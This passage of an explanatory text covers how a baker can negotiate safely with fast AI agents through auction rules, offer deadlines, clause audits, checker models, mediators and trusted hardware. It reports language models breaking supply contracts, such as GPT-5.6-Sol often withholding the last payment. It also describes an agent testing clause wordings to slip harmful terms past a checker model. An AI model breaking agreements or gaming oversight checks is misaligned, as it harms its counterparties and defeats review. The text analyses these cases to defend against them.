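A delay like the one in the Canadian case could hurt Rosa, because it protects whoever made the offer, fast or slow. Say a flour platform holds every acceptance for an hour, during which whoever made the offer may withdraw it. If Rosa posted the offer, she gets an hour to react to news. But if she accepts an offer of flour at €450 from the supplier's agent, the agent gets the hour. If the going price rises to €480, the agent withdraws. If the price falls to €420, the agent lets her acceptance stand, and she overpays by €3,000. A rule meant to protect slow parties therefore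 has to bind the fast side, whichever side makes the offer.

### Batches on blockchain exchanges

On many blockchain exchanges, a trade is publicly visible for some seconds before it takes effect, and a bot can trade ahead of it. Suppose a token costs €1.00 and a slow trader orders 1,000 of them, accepting any price up to €1.02. On its own, the order would push up the price, and the trader would pay €1.01 per token on average. But a bot detects the order and buys first, which raises the price further, so the trader pays the full €1.02 per token. The bot then sells its tokens at the higher price. This is called a sandwich attack, and here it costs the trader €10.

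In a batch with a single price per token, the bot's purchase and sale settle at the same price, so it gains nothing. CoW Protocol, a trading system on the Ethereum blockchain, works broadly this way. Users sign orders with a price limit, and competing programs called solvers propose ways to settle the whole batch. In 2023 Andrea Canidio and Robin Fritsch showed in a model that an exchange that trades in batches can eliminate profits from sandwich attacks and stale prices, as long as the bots compete.

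The trader still depends on whoever puts the batch together. A solver sees the orders before they settle and could bring the old problem back by misusing or leaking them. Rosa faces the same risk if she collects sealed bids through a platform that also works for one of the mills.

### Buyers that accept the first reply

Sometimes the buyer creates the reward for speed. In Magentic Marketplace, a Microsoft simulation, the first business to answer had a 10- to 30-fold advantage. The larger version, published in October 2025, had 100 customers and 300 businesses. Each customer wanted one to three items, such as particular dishes, plus one or two extras, such as parking, and a purchase succeeded only if it included all of them. An AI assistant, told to meet every requirement at the lowest price, searched for businesses, messaged their agents, received proposals and paid for one.

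The preference for the first proposal was weakest when GPT-4.1 hired contractors, but it still took the first proposal 60% of the time and the third 13.3% of the time. In some conditions, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 took the first proposal every time. Yet when the assistants were given search results with three identical businesses, the leading models chose each position about equally often. They could compare options on a list, so the problem seems to be that they bought before the other proposals arrived.

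Bansal and colleagues describe this as an advantage of speed over quality. But the selection rates record only the order in which proposals arrived, not how much cheaper a late proposal would have to be to win. Increasing the number of search results from three to a hundred also cut the customers' total gain, by 4.3% with GPT-4o and by 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4, possibly because more bad proposals arrived early.

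Later studies have found that order still matters to AI buyers, though they varied an option's place in a list, not when it arrived. *Advertising to Agents* (2026) reports an exploratory test with identical descriptions of software tools, in which the first on the list gained about 72 percentage points, although Claude preferred the second. *A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026), an October audit of AI shoppers, found a strong bias towards whatever came first. *PriceBench* (2026) treats this bias as an obstacle to measuring preferences, since a model that chooses by order has no measurable preference about price or quality. It is unclear whether the newest models still choose the first reply, so Rosa should test her own agent before relying on it.

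Her mandate could also forbid the agent to accept any offer before a closing time, however good the offer looks. Ordinary software would then shuffle the offers and calculate the annual cost of each. *Advertising to Agents* recommends similar rules for directories of software tools: a random order, facts in fixed fields, and no sales text where the agent makes its choice. A mill could enter its price, fees, delivery size and notice period in a form, so the agent would not read its brochure.

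### How an auction should end

A drawback of sealed bids is that a mill cannot improve its offer after seeing a better one. If Rosa instead runs an open auction, in which mills underbid each other, the closing rule matters.

Suppose the auction closes at noon on Friday. One mill has a human owner who could go down to €420 a tonne, and the other has an agent that could go down to €415. A minute before noon, the owner leads with a bid of €440. The agent bids €439 in the last second, the owner has no time to answer, and Rosa pays €439. If each new bid extended the auction by a working day, the owner would reply, and the two would push the price down to about €420, which would save Rosa €1,900 a year.

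Around 2000, two large auction sites used these two rules. eBay's auctions ended at a fixed time, while Amazon's continued until ten minutes had passed without a bid. Alvin Roth and Axel Ockenfels reported in 2002 that last-minute bids were far more common on eBay. Bidding late on eBay helps because many people enter a low bid and raise it only when somebody outbids them, and a last-minute bid leaves them no time to do that. If everyone instead entered an honest maximum at the start and let eBay's software raise the bid as needed, bidding early should work as well as bidding in the last second, since the winner pays only slightly more than the second-highest bid.

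The two sites also differed in other ways, such as their size and their customers, so in a 2005 laboratory experiment with Dan Ariely, Roth and Ockenfels changed only the ending rule. That was enough to reproduce the difference in late bidding.

Ten minutes suits people sitting at a computer, but a mill owner may need a day, and so may Rosa. She should also set a minimum price cut for each bid, because an agent that cut its price by one cent at a time could take 2,000 bids to get from €440 to €420, while cuts of €2 would take ten.

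### Offers that expire quickly

An agent can also use a deadline to stop Rosa from comparing offers. Suppose it offers her a contract that would save her €5,000, and next week she could get a quote from a second mill that would save her between €0 and €10,000, with all amounts equally likely. If the first offer stays open, she can take whichever is better. The second quote is better half the time, by €2,500 on average, so she can expect to save €5,000 + 0.5 × €2,500 = €6,250. If the first offer expires tonight, she must choose between a certain €5,000 and a gamble worth €5,000 on average. The deadline therefore costs her an average of €1,250, even though the terms of the contract are the same.

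In a model by the economists Mark Armstrong and Jidong Zhou (2016), a single seller usually gains by making it harder for buyers to shop around and come back. Buyers then choose with less information and may pay higher prices. If every seller does it, the sellers can end up worse off too.

Job markets have the same problem, with employers who demand an answer before the candidate has heard from anyone else. Muriel Niederle and Alvin Roth (2009) studied such offers in the laboratory. When firms could set very short deadlines and applicants could not back out after accepting, people made matches too early, before they knew enough to make good ones. Both conditions mattered, so a right to back out can do some of the work of a longer deadline. (Withdrawal after signing is a later step.)

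Rosa could announce that she ignores any offer open for less than three working days. An honest supplier would lose little, since its agent can produce the same draft again a few days later. She would occasionally miss a real bargain that cannot wait, such as a shipload of wheat. As with her €8,000 threshold, she has to keep to the rule even when an offer is tempting.

### What an open offer costs the supplier

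But she shouldn't ask for as much time as possible, because the supplier carries a risk while she decides. If the market price of flour rises, she takes the old offer and the supplier sells below the market price. If it falls, she buys elsewhere and the supplier gains nothing.

Suppose the agent would charge €415 a tonne for a contract she signed today, and €415 is also the going price. Say the going price typically moves by €4 in a day (its standard deviation), with rises and falls equally likely and each day's move independent of the last. After *n* days it has typically moved by €4 × √*n*. If the moves follow a normal distribution, the supplier's average loss from keeping the offer open is about 0.4 times that figure. A supplier that expects Rosa to use her option fully will add the loss to the price:

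| Offer stays open for | Average cost to the supplier, per tonne | Price to Rosa | Rosa's cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | €1.60 | €416.60 | €41,660 |
| 9 days | €4.79 | €419.79 | €41,979 |
| 25 days | €7.98 | €422.98 | €42,298 |

The 25 days of thinking time she asked for as protection put the contract outside her €42,000 limit, so she has to refuse a deal she would gladly have signed on the first day.

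The extra time may not be worth much to her either. Keeping the €5,000 offer open for a second quote was worth €1,250, but a contract at €415 already saves her €8,500. A second quote would beat that contract only 15% of the time, by €750 on average, so waiting for it is worth about €113. Nine days of waiting adds €479 to the price. When an offer is already good, she needs only enough time to read it properly, and allowing three days for that would add about €276 to the price.

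She could avoid most of that charge by accepting the market risk herself. The offer would stay open for three days, but its price would follow a published flour price until she signed. The supplier would then lose nothing by waiting, and neither side would gain by racing to act on the news. But she might find on the third day that flour had risen by €6, to €421, and that the contract no longer met her rule.

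A firm price makes more sense if she cannot easily follow the market or if a sudden rise would hurt her badly. She should ask for both a firm price and one linked to the published price, because the difference between them is what the supplier charges for carrying the risk.

### A timetable for the flour contract

Rosa could combine these rules in a single request to the mills:

1. She posts no standing offer of her own, so there is nothing to snipe. She asks for bids on a standard form and states her €42,000 limit.
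2. Bidding opens on a Monday and runs for at least a week. No agent, including hers, can close a deal before it ends.
3. Every mill can see the lowest bid so far, but not who made it. A new bid must be at least €2 a tonne lower, and each one in the last working day extends the auction by another working day.
4. The three best bids stay open for three working days after the close, with the price linked to a published flour price until she signs.
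5. If a mill changes any term during those three days, they start again for that mill's bid.

The fifth rule stops an agent from sending a small revision an hour before the deadline, when she has already read the old draft and has no time to read the new one. A mill could abuse this rule by revising its bid repeatedly, so she might allow each mill only one revision.

She can easily wait out the week of bidding if her current contract has months to run. If it ends on Friday, she can't, and the mills' agents may be able to work that out.

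With open bids, agents that meet in auction after auction may learn to stop undercutting each other, as sellers with fast pricing software sometimes do. If she suspects that, she can go back to sealed bids. If only one mill replies, the timetable still gives her time to read its contract, but only her €42,000 limit keeps the price down.

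## Checking a contract that took a machine to find

The timetable gives Rosa three working days to check the best bids, although a mill's agent may have tried a million versions to find one of them. She doesn't have to repeat that search, because a good contract that is hard to find can still be easy to check.

Rosa can store only two tonnes of flour, so the delivery plan for 100 tonnes needs at least 50 deliveries. The agent has to fit them around the mill's lorries, public holidays and her baking, and may have to try a huge number of combinations. To check the finished plan, Rosa works out how much flour she would have after each delivery, which a spreadsheet can do in a second.

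### Questioning a party that knows more

Other claims don't come with a list to tick off. Suppose a mill charges €20 a tonne extra for premium flour, and Rosa suspects that it is the standard flour in a different bag. The mill has a laboratory and she doesn't, but she can still settle the question:

1. She tosses a coin in private and, depending on the result, sends the mill an unlabelled sample of one flour or the other.
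2. The mill has to tell her which flour it is.
3. She repeats this ten times, with a new coin toss each time.

The laboratory gets all ten right if the flours differ, but if they are identical, the mill can only guess and has a 1 in 1,024 chance of getting all ten right.

This is an interactive proof, in which a weak verifier questions a powerful prover who may be lying. Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff introduced the idea in 1985. An honest prover can convince the verifier of a true claim (completeness). Any prover has only a small chance of convincing the verifier of a false claim, and the verifier knows that chance in advance (soundness). A faster computer would not help the mill cheat, because it cannot work out how Rosa's coin landed.

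AI models can learn to supply proofs of this kind. In *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness*, Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues (2024) trained a small model to find the greatest common divisor of two numbers and prove each answer. For 100 and 36, the answer is 4, and the proof consists of the numbers 4 and −11, because 4 × 100 − 11 × 36 = 4. Any number that divides both 100 and 36 must also divide that result, so no common divisor can be larger than 4. A short program can check the proof without knowing anything about the model. The best version answered correctly for 98.6% of pairs, and for 96.0% of pairs it also gave a valid proof.

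A model that is right 98.6% of the time may still be wrong about a particular user's case. Requiring a proof protects the user, because the checking program rejects every wrong answer, whichever model produced it. However, the user also has to reject the 2.6% of answers that were right but lacked a valid proof, and the method needs a separate trained model for each skill. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) proposes having one model find the answer and another put it into a checkable form without changing it. A mill could do the same, using any agent to find a contract and a second one to write out the dates and payments for Rosa.

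### Which claims Rosa can check

| Rosa's question | What the agent can supply | How she checks it |
|---|---|---|
| Does a year's flour cost at most €42,000? | A list of every payment | She adds it up |
| Will the deliveries fit in her store? | 50 dates and amounts | She works out her stock after each one |
| Is there no clause about product recalls? | A comparison with the standard form | She reads every difference |
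| Is it wise to fix the price for a year? | Forecasts and arguments | She can't, until the year is over |

The third question is harder than it looks. The agent can prove that a contract contains a recall clause just by pointing to it, but to prove that there is none, it has to account for every sentence. A search for the word "recall" would miss a clause about "costs arising from withdrawn goods".

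A person could instead check a few items at random. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, worked out how much a person can conclude from such checks when the person sometimes makes mistakes. Each check that a claim passes adds evidence for it. The person accepts the claim once the evidence reaches a level set in advance, and rejects it if any check fails.

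To apply their method to the delivery plan, suppose Rosa draws one of the 50 deliveries at random for each check, possibly the same one twice, and makes a slip in one check out of a hundred. If a bad plan might contain just one impossible delivery, she needs 150 checks to keep her risk of accepting it below 5%. If every slip on a good delivery makes it look bad, she would then accept a perfect plan only 22% of the time. Checking each of the 50 deliveries once would work much better. But if a bad plan always contained at least ten impossible deliveries, 14 random checks would be enough, and she would accept a perfect plan 87% of the time.

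Random checks are therefore good at catching widespread errors and poor at catching a single one. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, reach a similar limit from theory. One of their examples is a long legal contract in which every passage has to be correct and only a human can judge whether it is. They prove that a few spot checks can suffice if getting a small share of the individual judgments wrong would not change the overall verdict. This result applies to asking whether a contract is mostly in plain language, but not to asking whether it is free of harmful clauses, since one clause changes the answer. They cite a proof by Barbara, Chiesa and Guan that no efficient method works for every question that depends on outside judgments.

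### Defects that no computer can find

Some contracts are much easier to write than to check. Anyone can multiply 7,019 by 5,683 with pen and paper, but a person who sees only the result, 39,888,977, has to search for the two factors. If the number has 1,000 digits, no computer can find them in any plausible time. *Computational Complexity and Information Asymmetry in Financial Products* (Arora, Barak and colleagues, 2012) describes a hypothetical financial contract that pays out only if next January's unemployment rate, rounded to a whole number, is the last digit of a factor of such a number. The seller made the number by multiplying, so it knows the factors and can estimate what the contract is worth, but an investment bank that wanted to buy the contract could not.

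Nobody sells that contract, but Arora and colleagues found the same problem in derivatives that resemble real ones. A derivative is a contract whose payout depends on other assets, such as a bundle of loans. Suppose each derivative covers 100 loans, each with an even chance of default, and pays the buyer unless more than 60 default. If the loans default independently, the buyer isn't paid about 2% of the time.

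Now suppose some loans are "lemons" that always default, and only the seller knows which. Putting ten lemons into a bundle raises its chance of failure from 2% to about 12%. If the seller spread its lemons at random over thousands of derivatives, they would do little harm. So a dishonest seller concentrates them in some derivatives and charges full price for every derivative.

Buyers can see which loans are in which derivative, but not which loans are lemons. To detect the trick, they have to look for a group of loans that turns up too often in some group of derivatives. With 1,000 types of loan, 50 of them lemons, there are about 10⁸⁵ possible groups, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Computer scientists believe that even methods cleverer than trying every group would be too slow, but nobody has proved this, and the result depends on it.

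An honest seller also has no simple way to prove that its derivatives are clean. In some versions of the model, buyers cannot prove the manipulation even after they have lost their money, although every transaction was public. The difficulty depends on the size of the problem. With 20 types of loan and three lemons, there are only 1,140 possible groups of three, and a laptop could try them all.

A better defence is to change the form of the contract. Zuckerman (2010), in *Certifiably Pseudorandom Financial Derivatives*, showed that if the seller must assign loans to derivatives in certain fixed patterns, the placement of lemons barely affects the derivatives' value. The patterns spread the loans so evenly that no small group of them can be concentrated anywhere. Buyers then only have to check that the seller followed the pattern, which is easy.

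Rosa can use this idea. A mill may know which of its lots came from farms with a wet harvest, and if it chooses which lots to send her, it may send those. If the contract lets her draw lot numbers at random, the mill can't use that knowledge against her, and she doesn't need to test every lot. For the same reason, she should refuse any price formula that she can't calculate herself from published figures.

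### Calculating whether a contract can be kept

A contract can be free of tricks and still be hard to fulfil. Suppose each of the 50 deliveries has a 99.5% chance of arriving on time, independently of the others. If the contract requires every delivery to be on time, the mill has only a 78% chance of keeping it (0.995⁵⁰). If the contract allows one of the 50 to be a week late, the chance rises to 97%.

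Software can now estimate such figures for contracts in ordinary language. In *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language*, Sajja, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 5, Gemini 3.6 Flash and GPT-5.6-Sol negotiate supply contracts for a catering business. A separate language model translated each finished contract into exact conditions on prices, deliveries and payments. A program then calculated how likely the two sides were to meet those conditions if both tried, given random prices, spoilage and lost shipments. The researchers checked the translations by hand and found them all accurate, though the scenario was narrow and the negotiators had to state the main terms explicitly.

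Of the 159 contracts, 77.4% had at least a 95% chance of being kept, and 15.1% left one party worse off than no deal. When prices and losses varied a lot, the models often failed to find a contract that benefited both sides, although such contracts existed. They also left out clauses for when something went wrong, such as letting a missed delivery roll over to the next week.

Rosa could run this calculation on each of the best bids to learn whether the mill can keep the contract, but not whether it will. In a second experiment, the models carried out contracts with a partner that kept its word. GPT-5.6-Sol, as the customer, broke the contract in 90% of games, typically by withholding the last payment once it had all the goods. As suppliers, the three models broke it in 16% to 42% of games. The models were no more reliable when contracts were easier to keep, but instructing them not to break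 the contract first, or reminding them that the parties would deal with each other again, helped substantially.

### Too many terms at once

Even when Rosa can check each term, she may lose track of how the terms affect each other. A lower price might come with a longer notice period, and the notice period matters less if the deliveries are small. An agent can compare thousands of such combinations, while Rosa has to keep them in her head.

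In *From Overload to Convergence* (Parmar and Silpasuwanchai, 2026), 32 people negotiated a flat rental with GPT-4, which played the landlord. They had to agree on one, three, five or seven issues, such as the rent or which utilities it included, with seven options for each. Each side could see only its own scores. People's scores, as a share of the best possible, held steady up to three issues and fell sharply at five and again at seven. The paper cites a review of more than 300 papers that found a similar limit of three issues when people bargain with each other.

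They also tested a visual aid. After each message, a program used the landlord's offers so far to estimate which options the landlord was likely to accept. It coloured those options green on a grid if they were also good for the tenant, and a bar showed how close the two sides were to a deal. With this aid, people did about as well on seven issues as on one.

Part of that improvement may have come from practice, because everyone negotiated without the aid first. The landlord was also played by an old model. The limit of three issues is still a sensible starting point for Rosa. She could leave only the price, the notice period and the delivery size open, and take everything else from the standard form. If a mill insists on changing more, she can ask her agent for a table of what each change would cost in euros a year, so she has a single total to compare.

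### Auditing clauses at random

Suppose a mill refuses the standard form and sends its own contract with 200 clauses. One of them harms Rosa and is worth €2,000 to the mill. She has time to read only 20 clauses, so she picks them at random after the mill can no longer change the text. She has a 10% chance of finding the harmful one.

If the mill only has to delete a harmful clause when she finds it, the mill loses nothing by trying. So she asks for a deposit, which the mill forfeits if she finds such a clause. Cheating has a 90% chance of earning the mill €2,000, which is €1,800 on average. The mill has a 10% chance of losing the deposit, so the deposit must be at least €18,000 to cancel that gain. In general, if *G* is the mill's gain and *p* is her chance of finding the clause, the deposit must be at least *G* × (1 − *p*) / *p*.

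A shorter contract makes that sum much smaller. The last column assumes that when Rosa reads the harmful clause, she notices the problem only half the time.

| Text she has to check | Chance that her 20 clauses include the harmful one | Deposit needed | Deposit if she notices half the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 clauses | 10% | €18,000 | €38,000 |
| A contract capped at 40 clauses | 50% | €2,000 | €6,000 |
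| A standard form with 25 changes | 80% | €500 | €3,000 |
| A standard form with 20 changes | 100% | €0 | €2,000 |

The standard form works so well because ordinary software can compare the two texts and list every change, so the mill can't hide the clause anywhere else.

A mill may be unwilling to lock up €18,000, which is more than the whole €10,000 surplus. It might also fear that Rosa will call a harmless clause harmful to collect the deposit. Rosa and the mill would have to define "harmful" in advance, for instance as any payment missing from the price list, and have a third party hold the money.

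The audit is better at catching many small tricks than one big one. If the mill split its €2,000 gain over five harmful clauses, Rosa would find at least one of them 41% of the time, and a deposit of about €2,850 would be enough. A mill that understands this will put the whole gain into a single clause.

The agent may instead split one trick between two clauses that look harmless separately. Clause 12 might define "delivery" to include any attempted delivery, and clause 160 might charge €40 for every delivery. A random sample of twenty clauses would include both less than 1% of the time, so the deposit would have to exceed €207,000 to deter this.

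No realistic deposit can prevent that, so Rosa should change the contract instead. She could add a first clause that caps what she owes at €42,000 a year, whatever the other clauses provide. Then a hidden fee can't push her total above the cap, so she doesn't have to find it. She still has to check that no later clause overrides the first one, and the cap doesn't protect her from other harms, such as late deliveries.

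### Using a second AI as the checker

An AI model can read all 200 clauses in seconds. If it catches 90% of harmful clauses, the deposit in the example falls from €18,000 to about €222. But the model's average success rate may not apply to a clause that somebody designed to get past it.

Suppose the checker misses only one in a hundred wordings of a harmful clause. If the mill's agent can use the same model, it can test a thousand wordings in private, find about ten that get through, and send Rosa one of them.

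A second checker that also misses one wording in a hundred would help much more if its mistakes were unrelated to the first one's. Only one wording in 10,000 would then fool both, and an agent that tried a thousand would have about a 10% chance of finding one. If both models miss the same wordings, the second adds nothing. Zhang and colleagues note that AI judges tend to favour answers because of their position, their length or because the judge wrote them. Two models with the same bias would approve the same bad contract.

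Rosa can measure how much the two models' mistakes overlap before she relies on them. She gives both models 100 harmful clauses and compares which ones they miss. If each misses ten and the mistakes are unrelated, they should have about one in common. If they have eight in common, she should look for a different second model. She can also choose the checker at random after the mill has fixed its text, which makes it harder for the mill to practise against that checker.

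The theory of interactive proofs explains why independence matters. *On the works of Avi Wigderson* (2023) compares a verifier with two provers to a detective who questions two suspects. If the suspects can't talk to each other, the detective can compare their answers and catch lies that would be impossible to catch with one suspect. Two copies of the same model can give matching false answers without communicating, much like suspects who agreed on a story beforehand.

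Another approach is debate, in which one AI attacks the contract, another defends it, and a person decides. Chen, Kalai and Xi warn that debate relies on the two models being equally capable and on one of them being truthful. Rosa's purchasing agent might be much weaker than the mill's.

Experiments with AI checkers have given mixed results. Zhang and colleagues report simulations in which one language model questioned another about its answers to difficult exam questions. The answers that the checker accepted without revision were more accurate than the rest for some pairs of models but not others. The checker did reject most answers that the other model defended despite knowing they were wrong. *Trust but Verify* (2026), which introduced this method, states that the formal guarantees of interactive proofs do not carry over to ordinary language models.

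An AI's explanation can also mislead its reader. Zhang and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Si and colleagues in which a language model's explanations helped people check facts faster but also led them to accept convincing but wrong answers. In another study they cite, criticism written by a model helped people find flaws they would otherwise have missed.

If the checker reports a harmful clause, Rosa can read that clause and decide for herself, but a report that the contract is fine gives her nothing specific to check. She should therefore ask for the five clauses most likely to cost her money, with a worked example of how each could do so, and never for a verdict on the whole contract.

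### When people stop checking

All of these methods require someone to check. Habit and fatigue make people less attentive, as the studies of approval requests showed, but people may also stop checking because it no longer seems worth the effort.

*Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models a worker who can do a task by hand or give it to an AI, with or without checking the result. The worker weighs the time each option takes against the benefit of getting the task right. The best choice can change abruptly, so two workers who are almost equally good at spotting errors may behave completely differently. A better AI can also make the results worse, because the worker may then stop checking.

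Suppose Rosa hires a purchasing manager. An agent's contracts contain a €2,000 mistake 15% of the time, and the manager can find half of the mistakes by reading each contract for an hour, which costs €60. The manager cares about only half of the loss, or €1,000. Checking is worth 0.15 × 0.5 × €1,000 = €75 to the manager, which is more than the €60 cost, so the manager checks. Rosa's average cost per contract is 0.15 × 0.5 × €2,000 = €150 for missed mistakes plus €60 for the manager's time, a total of €210.

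Then she buys a better agent that makes the mistake only 11% of the time. Checking is now worth €55 to the manager, less than the €60 it costs, so the manager stops. Every mistake gets through, and Rosa's average cost per contract rises by €10, to 0.11 × €2,000 = €220.

Huang and colleagues illustrate their model with records of a clinician who diagnosed 38 cases with and without an AI's help. The clinician agreed with experts on all 14 findings in 17 cases when working alone. With the AI, the clinician did so in 15 cases and spent about a third less time. The AI alone matched the experts on all findings in 14 cases. The two-case difference in the clinician's results could easily be chance, but the model would explain it by saying that the clinician saved time by checking the AI's work lightly.

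In the model, the employer can remedy this by rewarding checking that she can observe. If Rosa pays her manager €10 for each contract checked, checking is worth €65 to the manager, who starts checking again. Rosa's average cost falls to €180: €110 for missed mistakes, €60 for time and €10 for the reward.

But a manager could collect the €10 by scrolling through the contract and ticking a box. Rosa can avoid this by planting a harmful clause in the manager's copy of one contract in five and paying €100 each time the manager finds it, instead of the €10. A manager who reads carefully finds half of the planted clauses and still earns €10 per contract on average, while one who only scrolls earns almost nothing. Rosa has to remove the planted clauses before anyone signs.

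## Using a trusted third party

Third parties can hold the deposit that deters a mill from hiding a harmful clause. They can also do other jobs for Rosa, each of which reduces a different advantage of the fast agent.

| Third party | What it does | Which advantage it weakens | What Rosa has to trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Escrow agent | Holds money until a stated condition is met | Commitment: her promises become credible too | It keeps the money safe and applies the condition as written |
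| Information carrier | Hears both sides' limits and reports only whether a deal is possible | Information: the agent can't infer her limit from her messages | It tells the other side nothing more |
| Mediator | Proposes terms, or acts for both sides at once | Reaction time: the agent can't wait for her move and exploit it | It follows the plan it published |
| Certifier | Tests a fact, such as the protein content of flour | Information: the mill no longer knows more about quality | It reports the true result, whoever pays |
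| Arbitrator | Decides disputes | Search: a loophole that took a thousand drafts to find may still fail | It is competent and impartial |

### Holding money and comparing limits

A customer that has paid into escrow can't withhold the last payment, as GPT-5.6-Sol often did in the catering experiment by Sajja and colleagues, and a supplier can't take the money and deliver nothing. For a trial order, Rosa could pay €840 to a bank, which passes it to the mill once a public weighbridge records two tonnes. The condition should be one that a stranger can check, because the two sides could disagree about whether the flour was "satisfactory".

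Escrow can also make her refusals credible. Suppose she deposits €8,000 with a notary, who will give it to a charity if she signs with a new supplier for more than €42,000 a year. Signing a contract that saves her €3,000 would now leave her €5,000 worse off, so the agent has good reason to believe she will refuse. But if no mill can meet her limit, she is stuck with her current supplier.

A third party that carries information helps when neither side wants to reveal its limit. Rosa tells a broker that she would pay up to €500 a tonne, the mill says it would accept as little as €400, and the broker announces the midpoint, €450. But the mill can work out Rosa's limit from the price (2 × €450 − €400 = €500) and use it next year. Each side can also gain by exaggerating. If Rosa reports €460, the price falls to €430 and she saves another €2,000. But if the mill also exaggerates and reports €470,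 the broker finds no overlap, and they lose the €10,000 surplus they would have shared.

The broker could instead name a price before hearing from anyone, such as a published flour price of €440, and ask each side in confidence whether it accepts. A lie can't change the price, so neither side gains by lying, and the mill learns only that Rosa would pay at least €440. But a published price of €510 would prevent a good deal. Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that when each side knows only its own limit and a worthwhile deal may or may not exist, no voluntary scheme can achieve every worthwhile deal without an outside subsidy.

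Rosa also has to trust the broker to set the price before it hears her answer. *Conditional Recall* (Schlegel and Sun, 2025) cites a result by Akbarpour and Li that many standard auctions stop working if the auctioneer can exploit what it learns from the bids.

### A mediator that moves for both sides

An ordinary mediator suggests terms that either side may refuse. *Robust Mediators in Large Games* (2015) calls a mediator weak if it can only recommend actions and strong if it can also verify what players report about themselves. The game theorists Dov Monderer and Moshe Tennenholtz studied a mediator that can act for players instead of only recommending actions. Each player chooses whether to let the mediator move for them, and it acts only for those who opt in.

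Suppose Rosa and the mill could cut delivery costs by showing each other their real schedules. If both share, each saves €2,000 a year. If only one shares, the other can claim the best delivery slots and saves €3,000, while the one that shared saves nothing. If both hide their schedules, each saves €1,000. Each saves €1,000 more by hiding, whatever the other does, so both hide. A fast agent has a further advantage if the schedules are sent one after the other, because it can wait for Rosa's and then withhold its own.

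A mediator now joins the example, with a published plan. If both sides delegate to it, it shares both schedules at the same moment. If only one side delegates, it hides that side's schedule. The table gives savings in thousands of euros, with Rosa's first. The four outcomes without a mediator form the prisoner's dilemma that *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used to test AI agents.

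| | Mill shares | Mill hides | Mill delegates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rosa shares | 2, 2 | 0, 3 | 0, 3 |
| Rosa hides | 3, 0 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| Rosa delegates | 3, 0 | 1, 1 | 2, 2 |

Rosa saves at least as much by delegating as by hiding, and she saves €1,000 more if the mill delegates too. But if both sides hide, neither gains by switching alone, so both may keep hiding.

Tewolde and colleagues restate the general result that a mediator can sustain any outcome every player prefers to some equilibrium of the original game. This doesn't determine how to divide the gains. Rosa and the supplier both prefer either €450 or €499 a tonne to no deal, and a mediator could sustain either price. *Mediated Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) reports a stronger result by Monderer and Tennenholtz, that some mediator always achieves the highest total payoff. That result holds only for symmetric games,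 and a bakery and a mill are not in symmetric positions.

Tewolde and colleagues had six language models play four such dilemmas, in which the models proposed mediators and voted on which one to use. On a scale where 0 means that everyone acts selfishly and 1 means that everyone cooperates, the average payoff rose from 0.07 without a mediator to 0.70 with one. The three best models got about 0.86 and the weakest, GPT-4o, got 0.24. In some games GPT-4o recognised that delegating was its best move but still chose at random, to "stay unpredictable". No people took part, but the differences between models suggest that a mediator is most helpful to those who understand its plan. Rosa should therefore write out a table like the one above before she opts in.

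She should also check what the plan does to people who opt out. *Improving Social Welfare While Preserving Autonomy via a Pareto Mediator* (2021) gives an example in which diners choose restaurants with limited seats. The mediator punishes one diner who didn't delegate by sending everyone who did to the same restaurant, and many of them go hungry too. If a trading platform made its bakeries boycott any mill that sold elsewhere, Rosa could lose her cheapest supplier.

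### Showing a secret without giving it away

Sometimes the thing for sale is information. Suppose Rosa has found a way to bake good bread from cheap flour. The method would earn a mill €10,000 by helping it sell more of that flour. If Rosa keeps the method to herself, it is worth €4,000 to her. The mill won't pay before its agent has seen the method, but once the agent has seen it, the mill can use it without paying. So Rosa doesn't show it, and together they miss out on a gain of €6,000.

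The economist Kenneth Arrow described this disclosure problem in 1962. *NDAI Agreements* (Stephenson, Miller and colleagues, 2025) cites a study of 1,600 start-ups seeking funding, which found that many relationships never form because the entrepreneur fears imitation. A non-disclosure agreement helps only if the secret's owner can detect a breach and prove it in court.

People can't forget a secret on demand, but software can. Stephenson and colleagues propose that both sides send AI agents into a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a computer that the machine's own operating system can't read. The sale would go like this:

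1. The mill gives its agent a spending limit. Rosa gives her agent the method and a minimum price.
2. Inside the protected area, her agent shows the method to the mill's agent, and the two bargain.
3. If both accept, the system releases the method to the mill and the payment to Rosa together.
4. If either one declines, or time runs out, the system deletes the whole session.

The model assumes that the agents equally split the gain over the two sides' outside options (the Nash bargaining solution), so Rosa would get €4,000 + €6,000/2 = €7,000 and the mill would keep €3,000. It also assumes that the agents are loyal and can judge what the method is worth. When Stephenson and colleagues let the buyer's agent make random payment errors, the spending limit protected the buyer from the worst errors. In their example, where inventions are worth between 0 and 1, the buyer still gained on average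 with errors of up to 0.6, rather than 0.4 without the limit.

Rosa could instead use cryptography to prove that her method has certain properties without revealing the method. But the mill would have to know which properties to ask about. Stephenson and colleagues imagine a buyer who wants a forklift, asks only for proof that the item can lift 10,000 pounds, and ends up with an elephant.

*Language Models Can Reduce Asymmetry in Information Markets* (2024) describes a simulated market in which AI buyers inspected information and then forgot whatever they didn't buy. Inspection led to better outcomes, although the models showed some irrational biases. In *Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference* (2025), Shumailov, Ramage and colleagues suggest that a capable model could be the trusted third party if it keeps no memory and strict rules limit its inputs and outputs. Duddu and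 He presented a working prototype of this idea in *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (September 2026).

### How far to trust the hardware

Before Rosa's software sends the method, it asks the chip for an attestation. The chip computes a fingerprint of the program it is running, adds a random number that her software just chose, and signs both with a secret key. The fingerprint shows whether this is the program both sides agreed on, and the random number shows that the attestation is new. She still has to trust the chip's manufacturer, and somebody has to read the program to check that it deletes the session.

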